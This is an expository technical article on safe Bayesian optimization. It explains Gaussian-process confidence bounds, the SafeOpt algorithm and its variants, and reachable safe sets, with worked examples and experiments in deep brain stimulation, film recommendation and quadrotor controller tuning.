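# Safe exploration by expanding a certified safe region

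## Unknown functions, confidence bounds and safety thresholds

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some trials would do harm. One family of methods handles it by expanding a certified safe region. The learning algorithm starts from a few options already known to be safe, measures how they perform, uses the measurements to show that similar options are safe too, and looks for the best option among those certified so far. Most of these methods grew out of Bayesian optimization, which maximizes a function that takes a lot of time or money to measure by fitting a statistical model to past measurements and using the model to pick the next one. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) lists quadrotors, rotational drives and legged robots among the machines that engineers have tuned safely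 this way.

A deep brain stimulator is an implant that treats tremor with electric pulses. Clinicians choose its electrode contacts and the strength, length and frequency of the pulses by trial and error, because the right settings depend on where the electrode sits and on the patient's anatomy. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (Sarikhani, Ferleger et al., 2022) tested an algorithm that chose these settings for 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and the patients rated side effects such as tingling or muscle contractions from 0 to 3. In one phase a clinician set the highest safe amplitude beforehand, and in the other the algorithm had to find the tolerable limit itself, up to 5 volts. The algorithm needed 17.7 settings on average when it had to find the limit,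 compared with 15.1 when the clinician set it. The best automated settings suppressed tremor about as well as the patients' existing clinical ones.

In neuromodulation, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, as Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) point out in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*. Sensitivity differs from patient to patient, so one fixed range of permitted values can't be used for everyone.

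Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Let D be a finite set of decisions (here, stimulation settings) and f(x) the unknown value of decision x. At trial t the algorithm picks a decision xₜ and observes yₜ = f(xₜ) + nₜ, where nₜ is noise. It should find a decision with the largest possible f, subject to the rule that

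f(xₜ) ≥ h for every trial t,

where h is the safety threshold. Since f is unknown, so is the set of safe decisions. Benefit and harm need not share one function: Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, maximize a utility f while separate safety functions, such as the patient's comfort, must each stay above a threshold of their own. The version with a single function already contains the main difficulty.

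### Safety at every trial

Safe exploration differs from ordinary constrained optimization because the constraint must hold in every trial. An engineer tuning a controller may want the finished product to overshoot its target by no more than some limit, but may not care if a few test runs overshoot badly. Stenger and colleagues reserve the word "safe" for stricter cases, in which a single violation could damage the equipment, as when a chemical reactor must never exceed a critical temperature. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, cover both kinds of case by giving the algorithm a budget of failures, which can be fairly large if a failure crashes an expensive simulation but is zero if a failure hurts someone.

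Even when no violations are allowed, safety can be guaranteed only with some probability, because measurements are noisy and no number of them reveals f(x) exactly. The guarantee is that all trials in a run are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the user picks. A 99% guarantee for each trial separately would be much weaker, because a violation could become likely over a few hundred trials.

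### Predicting decisions nobody has tried

To judge a setting before trying it, the algorithm needs a model that carries information over from other settings. The usual choice is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of decisions follow a joint normal distribution. A GP has a mean function, which most authors set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common kernel is the squared exponential,

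k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²).

The kernel equals 1 when the two decisions coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale l. A patient who does well at 2.0 volts will probably do about as well at 2.1 volts on the same contact, and the kernel specifies how strongly the two outcomes are correlated. Matérn kernels, another popular family, have an extra parameter ν, and a smaller ν allows rougher functions.

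After t measurements the model's estimate at any decision x (the posterior mean) and its uncertainty (the posterior variance) have closed formulas:

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ y

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here y is the vector of measurements, kₜ(x) is the vector of covariances between x and the decisions already measured, Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among those decisions, I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at k(x, x) and shrinks when the algorithm measures decisions similar to x. It depends on which decisions the algorithm has measured, but not on the measured values.

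For example, suppose λ = 0.1, the threshold h is 0, and we have taken one measurement, which returned the value 1 at the first setting. The lower and upper bounds are the mean minus and plus two standard deviations.

| Distance from the measured setting, in length scales | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.51 |
| 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.72 |
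| 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | −1.08 | 2.18 |
| 1.26 | 0.41 | 0.90 | −1.39 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 | 2.01 |

Three length scales away the measurement has almost no effect, and the prediction is back to where it stood before any data came in.

### Why optimism breaks the rule

Any algorithm that learns while it optimizes has to divide its trials between exploration, which means measuring where it knows little, and exploitation, which means measuring where it expects good results. Either one alone does badly. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, note that always measuring where the variance is largest wastes trials on regions where no maximum could lie, while always measuring where the mean is highest tends to get stuck at a shallow local peak. Their algorithm, GP-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), combines the two by picking the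 decision with the highest upper bound:

xₜ = argmax over x in D of μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜ σₜ₋₁(x),

where βₜ sets the width of the bounds. The reasoning behind this optimism is that both possible outcomes help. If the decision is as good as its upper bound, the algorithm has found something valuable; if it is not, the measurement pulls the bound down and the search moves elsewhere.

The second outcome could harm a patient. In the table, the upper bound is highest at 1.26 length scales from the only setting with data, so GP-UCB tries that point next. The lower bound there is −1.39, and under the model there is about a one in three chance that the true value is below the safety threshold. Because uncertainty raises the upper bound, GP-UCB tends to choose settings that have not been shown to be safe. No choice of βₜ fixes this, because the selection rule does not include the threshold h.

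The guarantee for GP-UCB permits such trials. Srinivas and colleagues bound the cumulative regret, which is the sum over all trials of the gap between the best possible value and the value obtained. They prove that for common kernels it grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average regret per trial goes to zero. An algorithm that made √T painful choices in T trials, such as 100 in 10,000, could still satisfy that criterion.

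Sui and colleagues ran GP-UCB on problems with a safety threshold. On data from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad configuration of the stimulating electrodes is often painful, it violated the threshold rather quickly. They also tested it on film ratings, using the average rating as the threshold. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, its fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which that user had rated below the threshold. GP-UCB violates thresholds in this way because it is designed to accept poor results now for better ones later.

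### Bounds that hold everywhere at once

Two standard deviations was a rule of thumb. Practitioners often use it, or three, although Stenger and colleagues note that such shortcuts often invalidate the theoretical guarantee. A certificate needs confidence bounds ℓₜ(x) and uₜ(x) for which

ℓₜ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ uₜ(x) for all decisions x and all trials t

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The "for all" matters because the algorithm consults the bounds at every decision after every measurement, and then acts where they look favourable. Bounds that were each right 95% of the time on their own would very likely be wrong somewhere among thousands of decisions, and the algorithm might well go to that spot.

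The posterior variance alone cannot deliver this. The patient's response is one fixed function and did not come out of a lottery over functions, a difficulty that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out with care. The proofs therefore need an assumption about f itself, and the usual one limits its RKHS norm. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the collection of functions that one can build by adding up kernel-shaped bumps, f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A single bump of height 2 has norm 2, if k(x, x) = 1. Functions that wiggle sharply need large bumps of opposite sign close together, and these push the norm up. The definition implies, again with k(x, x) = 1, that

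|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

If two settings have a covariance of 0.99, a function of norm 1 can differ between them by at most 0.14, and a function of norm 10 by at most 1.4. Assuming that the norm is at most B therefore limits how abruptly the patient's response can change between similar settings.

With that promise the bounds take the form μₜ(x) ± βₜσₜ(x), up to small differences in how authors number the trials. In the version that Fiedler and colleagues describe as the most common in analyses of safe optimization, which requires a λ of at least 1 in the model,

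βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R limits the size of the noise. A more complex function, noisier measurements or a stricter δ all widen the bounds.

The remaining symbol, γ, is the information gain, the most that a given number of measurements could reveal about the function. Measurements at a set A of decisions give ½ ln det(I + K_A/λ) of information, where K_A is the matrix of covariances among them, and γₜ is the largest value of this quantity over all sets of t decisions. Srinivas and colleagues show that the information from a set of measurements also equals a sum with one term, ½ ln(1 + σₜ₋₁²(xₜ)/λ), for each trial, so a measurement adds more where the model's uncertainty was larger. In the example above, the first measurement gives 1.20 units of information and a second one at the same setting gives only 0.32.

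The growth rate of γₜ therefore measures how hard the function is to learn. If f is linear in d variables, γₜ grows no faster than d log t. For the squared exponential kernel, the bound is (log t)^(d+1), which still grows slowly when d is small. For Matérn kernels, the bound is a power of t, with an exponent that gets closer to 1 as the functions get rougher or the dimension rises. If the value at each decision were independent of all the others, γₜ would grow in proportion to t until the algorithm had tried every decision.

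Many of the methods also use a plainer measure of regularity, the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two decisions. If a setting has the value 3, the threshold is 1, and f changes by at most 2 per volt, then every setting within 1 volt on the same contact is safe, whatever shape f has. The two assumptions are related. For the squared exponential kernel, a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/l. Somebody still has to supply B or L, and the data cannot establish either one without further assumptions.

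### What the algorithm must have before it starts

Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about f. If nothing limits how f may vary, then after any number of measurements there is a function that agrees with f at every measured decision and lies below h at all the others. The data cannot rule out this function, so the algorithm could never certify a decision it had not already tried, and would be restricted to the ones it began with.

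Regularity alone is also not enough to start the algorithm. Before the first measurement, a GP with mean zero and variance 1 gives every decision the same lower bound, −2 in the example, so none passes a threshold of 0. Only a measurement could raise a lower bound, but the algorithm may not take one until some decision has passed. Sui and colleagues therefore add a seed set of decisions known to be safe before learning starts. A high prior mean would also let the algorithm start, but it would declare every decision safe without evidence for any of them. A seed set assumes safety only for a few decisions that people have grounds to trust, such as well-studied therapies or a cautious controller already in use.

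*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) computes the bounds differently but still assumes a non-empty seed set, as does *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026). Methods differ in how much the seed set must contain. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) requires a rich seed set, whose size for linear constraints grows in proportion to the dimension, but in return it can guarantee reaching the best safe decision. The approach of Sui and colleagues can begin from a single safe decision, but it requires a known Lipschitz constant and does not guarantee that the search will reach the optimum.

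### What may be tried and what is worth trying

Given a seed set and valid bounds, an algorithm can reconcile optimism with safety fairly simply by using the two bounds for different purposes. It uses the lower bound to determine which settings it may try. In the table, with h = 0, every setting within about a third of a length scale of the measured one passes, but the promising one at 1.26 does not. The settings that pass, together with the seed set, make up the certified safe set.

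The upper bound then determines which of the permitted trials are worth making. A certified decision is worth measuring if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified safe set, since it could still be the best decision there. Such a decision is called a potential maximizer. A certified decision may also be worth measuring if a result as good as its upper bound would certify new decisions. Measuring such a decision, called an expander, can be useful even when its own value is mediocre, which is a reason to measure that ordinary optimization does not have. Kim and colleagues find this pairing of a pessimistic test for safety with an optimistic test for expansion in the literature that followed SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues.

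If the upper bound is too high, the algorithm wastes one trial on a setting that turns out to be useless. A lower bound that is too high is more dangerous because it can put a harmful setting into the certified safe set, and the algorithm may then test that setting on a patient.

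## How SafeOpt certifies a safe set and enlarges it

SafeOpt is a loop that computes the bounds, works out which decisions are safe, picks the safe decisions worth measuring, and measures one of them. Stenger and colleagues call its way of finding the safe set the most popular one in controller tuning. Later methods often change the statistics but keep the loop. For example, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still selects its trials by the rule that Sui and colleagues published ten years earlier.

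### The loop, line by line

SafeOpt takes as input the finite set of decisions D, the GP's kernel and noise variance, the Lipschitz constant L, the threshold h and the seed set S₀. Before the first trial, it gives every seed the interval [h, ∞), because the user vouches that the seed's value is at least h. It gives every other decision the whole real line.

At trial t the GP supplies a fresh interval for each decision,

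Qₜ(x) = [μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x)],

and SafeOpt intersects it with the interval left over from earlier trials:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x).

The bounds ℓₜ(x) and uₜ(x) are the ends of Cₜ(x), and wₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x) is its width. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so if the new intervals at some decision are [0.4, 1.8] and then [0.2, 1.5], it uses [0.4, 1.5]. Without the intersection, a low reading or a growing βₜ could lower ℓₜ(x) and remove decisions from the certified safe set. Intersecting the intervals doesn't increase the probability of error, because the bounds hold for all trials at once, and a value that lies in every interval also lies in their intersection. However, a wrong interval has a permanent effect, because no later measurement can lower ℓₜ(x).

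The next line computes the certified safe set:

Sₜ = all x′ in D for which ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁.

The test uses the worst case, in which f(x) equals its lower bound ℓₜ(x) and f falls away from x at the maximum rate L. If f would still be at or above the threshold h at x′, then x′ is safe. Each certified decision x therefore certifies every decision within a distance of (ℓₜ(x) − h)/L, measured or not.

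SafeOpt then looks for expanders. For each certified x it counts the decisions that x could newly certify if its value turned out to equal its upper bound:

gₜ(x) = the number of x′ outside Sₜ with uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The set of expanders, Gₜ, contains every certified x with a count above zero. The size of the count doesn't matter, so a decision that might let SafeOpt certify one neighbour ranks no lower than one that might let it certify fifty. The set of potential maximizers, Mₜ, contains the certified decisions that could still be the best.

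Finally, SafeOpt measures the decision in Gₜ or Mₜ with the widest interval and updates the GP. While Sₜ stays the same, Gₜ and Mₜ can only shrink, because the intervals only get narrower, but both may grow when new decisions enter Sₜ. A user who wants an accuracy of ε can stop once no interval in Gₜ or Mₜ is wider than ε and choose the certified decision with the highest lower bound.

The table shows which way each step leans.

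| Step | What it relies on | Pessimistic or optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying x′ from x | Lower bound at x, steepest slope L | Pessimistic about both |
| Finding expanders | Upper bound at x, steepest slope L | Optimistic about the value, pessimistic about the slope |
| Finding potential maximizers | Upper bound at x, lower bounds of its rivals | Optimistic about x, pessimistic about the rivals |
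| Choosing the next trial | Width of the interval | Neither |
| Adopting a final decision | Lower bound | Pessimistic |

The optimistic steps only affect which of the certified decisions SafeOpt measures next. They never admit a decision to Sₜ.

### An example on the integers

Let the decisions be the integers from −10 to 10, with L = 1, h = 0 and 0 as the only seed. Suppose the measurements so far put f(0) between 1.2 and 2.6, and further measurements at 0 narrow this to between 2.1 and 2.3. Since L is 1, the test takes the bound and subtracts the distance.

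| Decision | Lower bound minus distance, at first | Upper bound minus distance, at first | Lower bound minus distance, later | Upper bound minus distance, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| ±2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| ±3 | −1.8 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 |

At first, the lower bound on f(0) certifies ±1 but not ±2. The upper bound would be enough to certify ±2, so 0 is an expander. If f(0) were close to 2.6, measuring there would eventually prove ±2 safe. The later bounds do certify ±2, and 0 is then no longer an expander because even the upper bound of 2.3 is too low to certify ±3.

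If the measurements had instead put f(0) between 1.3 and 1.8, 0 would also have stopped being an expander, but without certifying any new points. If the true value of f(0) is exactly 2, the lower bound approaches 2 without reaching it and the upper bound stays above 2, so 0 remains an expander for ±2 however often we measure it. No algorithm can settle this case with noisy data, which is why the reachable set, the benchmark for how far the expansion can get, depends on an accuracy ε.

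Once ±2 are in the certified safe set, SafeOpt can use them to expand it further. Suppose nobody has measured at 2 yet, so the GP's own bounds there are −0.5 and 2.4. Trying 2 is still safe, because the measurements at 0 and the Lipschitz constant show that f(2) is at least 0.1. With an upper bound of 2.4, the decision 2 is an expander for 3 and 4.

### Why the certified decisions are safe

The theorem of Sui and colleagues has a safety half and an optimality half. For safety, it assumes that

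- f has Lipschitz constant L and an RKHS norm within the stated limit,
- the noise is bounded and averages zero whatever happened in earlier trials,
- the seed set is not empty and every seed is safe,
- βₜ is large enough for the bounds to hold at all decisions and trials with probability at least 1 − δ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, f(xₜ) ≥ h for every trial t, and after a finite number of trials SafeOpt finds a decision within ε of the best one in the reachable set.

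Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, write out the safety proof in a few lines. Suppose the bounds hold. The seeds are safe by assumption. Any other decision x′ in Sₜ passed the test from some certified x, and so

h ≤ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).

The three inequalities follow from the test itself, the validity of the lower bound and the Lipschitz condition, in that order.

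The risk does not build up as the set grows. δ limits the probability that at least one bound is wrong, and if none is wrong, every certification is correct. A decision certified through a chain of twenty others is therefore as trustworthy as a neighbour of the seed. The proof also does not depend on how SafeOpt picks its next trial, so any rule that chooses from Sₜ is equally safe, including one that never enlarges the set.

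The theorem requires very wide bounds. Sui and colleagues took their width from the analysis of GP-UCB, which gives √(2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ)) standard deviations, where B limits the squared norm. With an information gain of 10 at trial 100 and δ = 0.05, the width is about 1,150 standard deviations. The newer formula given earlier gives about 6 under the same conditions if B and R are both 1. Even so, when Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known implementations in 2024, all of them used heuristic factors instead of valid bounds.

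### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

The GP already provides a lower bound at x′ itself, so the detour through a neighbour may seem unnecessary. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that accepts either kind of evidence. It certifies x′ if

max{ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′), ℓₜ(x′)} ≥ h

for some x that is already certified. Setting L to infinity leaves only the GP test. The safety proof then shrinks to one step, because ℓₜ(x′) ≥ h and a valid lower bound together give f(x′) ≥ h.

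Either test can certify more settings than the other. In the earlier example with a single measurement of 1, the lower bound at the measured setting was 0.31. If f can change by at most 1 per length scale, the Lipschitz test certifies settings up to 0.31 length scales away, and the GP test gets slightly further, to 0.33. If we repeat the measurement until we know almost exactly that the value there is 1, the Lipschitz test reaches nearly a full length scale. The GP test, still with bounds of two standard deviations, stops at 0.47, because repeatedly measuring one setting leaves much of the uncertainty about its neighbours.

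Most practitioners have dropped the Lipschitz constant L. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot. They removed L because it was one more parameter to tune. If L is too small, unsafe settings can get through, and if it is too large, the safe set expands more slowly. The kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness, and engineers find the kernel easier to choose than L.

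Without L, expanders need a new definition. For each certified x, Berkenkamp and colleagues pretend that a noiseless measurement at x has returned its upper bound. They then recompute the GP's lower bounds elsewhere and count how many new decisions would be certified. If there are any, x is an expander. Doing this for every certified decision takes a lot of computation, but SafeOpt only needs the expander with the widest interval. It therefore ignores any decision whose interval is narrower than the widest one among the potential maximizers, checks the rest from widest to narrowest, and stops at the first expander.

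Using the GP test alone weakens the optimality half of the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues can still prove safety, but they say it is difficult to prove that the algorithm explores the whole reachable set. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* keeps the form of the Lipschitz expander test but replaces L·d(x, x′) with the RKHS norm multiplied by a distance computed from the kernel. The user then has to supply an upper bound on the norm but no separate Lipschitz constant.

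### Why optimism inside the safe set is not enough

Since any choice from Sₜ is safe, a simpler algorithm suggests itself: run GP-UCB, but only on certified decisions. Sui and colleagues call this SAFE-UCB. It computes Sₜ exactly as SafeOpt does and then picks the decision in it with the highest upper bound. It has no expanders. The certified safe set does grow under SAFE-UCB, but only when a decision that looks good for its own sake happens to certify its neighbours. Suppose the decisions are the integers from 0 to 6, again with L = 1 and h = 0, and f has a shallow valley:

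| Decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Every value is above the threshold, and the best decision is 6. Starting from 0, both algorithms soon certify 1 and 2. Suppose the lower and upper bounds are now 2.8 and 2.95 at 0, 1.5 and 2.3 at 1, and 0.6 and 1.8 at 2. SAFE-UCB measures 0, which has the highest upper bound, and will keep doing so indefinitely. The true value at 0 is 2.9, so a valid upper bound there can never fall below 2.9, and the upper bounds at 1 and 2 are already lower. To certify 3, the algorithm would need a lower bound of at least 1 at decision 2, where it never measures.

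SafeOpt measures decision 2 next because its upper bound of 1.8 makes it an expander for 3, and its interval is wider than those of 0 and 1. A few measurements raise its lower bound above 1 and certify 3. Decision 3 then certifies 4, and 4 certifies 5 and 6. To reach the best decision, SafeOpt has to measure 2 and 3, the two worst in the table.

Other optimization rules have the same problem. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it for max-value entropy search, which picks the measurement expected to give the most information about the optimum's value. In the paper's example, safety is a separate function from the objective, and the true safe optimum lies to the right of the certified safe set. The objective is low at the set's right edge, so the method measures near the left edge, where the best decision in the current set probably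 lies, and the set stops growing toward the true safe optimum.

Their remedy adds a second score, which measures how much a trial would reveal about whether some uncertified decision is safe. Each trial tests the decision with the highest value on either score. This also replaces SafeOpt's rule of measuring the decision with the widest interval, which Bottero and colleagues regard as only an indirect way to learn about safety. That rule works poorly, for example, when some decisions give much noisier measurements than others, because a noisy decision's interval can stay wide when measuring it reveals little.

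### The original experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB and GP-UCB on artificial functions, film ratings and spinal stimulation data. For the artificial test, they drew 100 random functions from a GP with a squared exponential kernel, over a 50 × 50 grid of decisions. They started SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB from 100 different random safe seeds on each function, and ran every test for 100 trials. They estimated L from the slopes of several functions drawn from the same GP.

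The score was the gap between the best value in the reachable set and the best value the algorithm had found. SafeOpt's gap was smaller than SAFE-UCB's on average, because some SAFE-UCB runs got stuck behind boundary points only slightly above the threshold, as in the valley example. GP-UCB ended with a negative gap because it ignored the threshold and could find optima outside the reachable set, but a number of its trials were unsafe. The two safe algorithms were very unlikely to sample below the threshold. These conditions were ideal, since the functions came from the same model the algorithms used to predict them.

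The film test used a public data set of ratings by 943 people for 1,682 films. Sui and colleagues summarized each film by 20 numbers and modelled a new user's ratings as a GP over them. The algorithms made up to 300 recommendations, choosing only films that the user had rated, and received the user's rating as feedback. For the user who started from *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. SAFE-UCB stayed closer to the seed, with *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The user had rated all of these films above the threshold.

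Over the whole test, the two safe algorithms made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely. The guarantee does not rule this out, because real people's ratings may not follow the fitted model. SafeOpt explored a slightly larger part of the reachable set than SAFE-UCB. The film data are a weak test of optimization because ratings only run from 1 to 5 and all three algorithms quickly found a top-rated film.

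In the spinal data, each decision was an electrode configuration, given by four numbers for the positions of the cathode and the anode. The value was the activity that the stimulation triggered in a rat's leg muscles. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to 351 stimulations covering 126 distinct configurations. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB both safely explored a large part of the reachable set. On average, the configurations they tried were about equally good, and clearly better than those GP-UCB tried. The real data therefore support the safety test much more strongly than they support the search for expanders, whose benefit was clear only on the artificial functions. Expanders help when the search must cross a mediocre region to reach a good one, and these two data sets may not have contained many such regions.

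### Several constraints at once

In all three tests, the quantity being maximized also had to stay above the threshold. In robotics, performance and safety often need separate measures, because a controller that reacts very strongly may keep a robot close to its path on average and still overshoot or demand more than the motors can deliver. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore extended the algorithm to SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), which maximizes a performance function f while keeping each of any number of safety functions s₁, …, s_q at or above zero. A safety function might be the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle during a test run. Each experiment returns a noisy measurement of every function, and each function has its own bounds.

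A decision x′ enters the certified safe set only if it passes the Lipschitz test for every safety function. Measurements at different settings can supply the evidence for different functions. For example, measurements at one setting can show that x′ keeps its distance from the obstacle, and measurements at another that it does not overheat the motors. A decision therefore counts as an expander if a good result there could certify x′ for just one of the functions. The potential maximizers depend only on the bounds for f. Among the expanders and potential maximizers, the algorithm measures the decision with the widest interval for any function. Because the functions can have very different units, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the widths first, so that the function with the largest numbers does not determine every choice.

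The safety proof is the same as before, applied to each function in turn. The bounds must now hold for all the functions jointly, so that the probability of violating any constraint over the whole run is at most δ.

### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

For the first robot test, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the original setting with a single function. They tuned two controller gains of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor whose built-in control software they could not inspect. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move 1 metre sideways, and the score penalized position errors, abrupt movement and control effort. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of gains, including some certain to cause a crash. It started from gains of (−0.4, −0.4), which kept the drone stable but performed poorly.

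The threshold had to be lower than this first controller's score, because without a margin between the two, SafeOpt could not have certified any neighbours.

The first three trials stayed close to the starting point. The algorithm then took larger steps to expand the certified safe set, and finally concentrated on the area near the best gains. Performance stayed at or above the threshold for all 30 combinations it tried, and the best one gave a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with gains of (0.1, 0.1), where the model's uncertainty was greatest, and that controller is unstable. The bounds were two standard deviations wide, so the theorem does not cover these flights. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant factor like this roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run.

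The next experiment shows that the choice of safety function matters, because even a reliable guarantee about position error could not prevent a crash. The algorithm tuned a more sophisticated controller with two parameters: a time constant, where a lower value means a more aggressive response, and a damping ratio. The score was the average position error, which was again the only constraint at first. Aggressive controllers score well because they move the drone to its target quickly. Starting from a time constant of 0.9, the algorithm eventually classified values as low as 0.3 as safe. Controllers this aggressive amplify sensor noise, and the drone had a serious crash that ended the experiment.

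Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second safety function that limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, since fast rotation is a sign that a drone is oscillating around its target. This limit was tight, because the manoeuvre is hard to perform with less than 0.4 radians per second. With the extra constraint, the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it violated either limit. It found that more damping allowed a slightly lower time constant, and performance improved without the dangerous rotation.

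In the last series of flights, the drone followed a circle with a radius of 1 metre, at first at 1 metre per second. The average position error had to stay below 0.2 metres, and the limit on angular velocity still applied. Every controller the algorithm tried stayed within both limits. Berkenkamp and colleagues then raised the speed step by step. They added speed to the GP as a further input, so that data from flights at one speed also helped predict performance at slightly higher speeds. They always chose the highest speed for which the algorithm could already certify some controller. The slower flights therefore supplied safe starting points for the faster ones, and nobody had to specify them by hand. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second, using a less aggressive controller than the one that had worked best at 1 metre per second. At any higher speed it would have exceeded the limit on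 position error.

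## Safe optima that stay out of reach, and ways to get to them

SafeOpt is guaranteed to find a decision within ε of the best one in the reachable set. If a better safe decision lies outside that set, SafeOpt will never try it. Whether this happens depends on the shape of f, the grid of decisions, and how much the user is willing to assume.

### How far a Lipschitz certificate can reach

Sui and colleagues define the reachable set one step at a time. Suppose an algorithm knows f to within ε at every decision in a set S. Using the Lipschitz constant L, it can then certify every decision in

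R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

R_ε is called the one-step reachability operator. It is SafeOpt's certification test with f(x′) − ε in place of the lower bound. The new decisions may certify others in turn, so we apply the operator to its own result until the set stops growing. If we start from the seed set S₀, the final set is the closure R̄_ε(S₀), which is the exact definition of the reachable set. The benchmark for SafeOpt is the best value in it:

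f*_ε = the maximum of f(x) over all x in R̄_ε(S₀).

For example, let L = 1 and h = 0, let 0 be the only seed, and let f have these values:

| Decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |

Every decision is safe, and the best one is 7. Decision 0 has a value of 3, so with exact measurements (ε = 0) it certifies every decision within a distance of 3, which adds 1, 2 and 3. Decisions 1 and 2 certify nothing beyond 3. Decision 3 has a value of only 0.4, which is too low to certify decision 4, a distance of 1 away. The expansion therefore stops, and f*₀ is 3, the value of the seed. The three new decisions the algorithm tried are all worse than the seed, and it never reaches decision 7, which has a value of 4.

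Noisy measurements make the reachable set even smaller. Decisions 0, 1 and 2 each have exactly the value needed to certify 3, so the expansion stops at 2 for any ε above 0.

### Could another algorithm certify more?

Sui and colleagues say it is easy to see that no algorithm that learns f only to within ε can ever certify a decision outside R̄_ε(S₀). This is nearly right if the Lipschitz constant is all that anyone knows about f. To see why, take the exact values in R̄₀(S₀) and let a second function fall away from them as steeply as L allows:

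g(x) = the maximum of f(x′) − L·d(x′, x) over all x′ in R̄₀(S₀).

In the example, g equals f at decisions 0 to 3, but it is −0.6 at decision 4 and −3.6 at decision 7. It satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so an algorithm cannot determine from measurements at decisions 0 to 3 whether the true function is f or g. An algorithm that certified decision 4 would be wrong whenever the true function was g.

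The claim needs a small correction when ε is above 0. An estimate guaranteed to be within ε may be much closer, so an algorithm can, with luck, certify some decisions outside R̄_ε(S₀). It can't certify any outside R̄₀(S₀), because a valid lower bound never exceeds f. The algorithm in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) has this limit too. It certifies a decision if a measured value, minus the largest possible noise and L times the distance to that decision, is still above the threshold. It also computes confidence intervals, but uses them only to choose the next trial.

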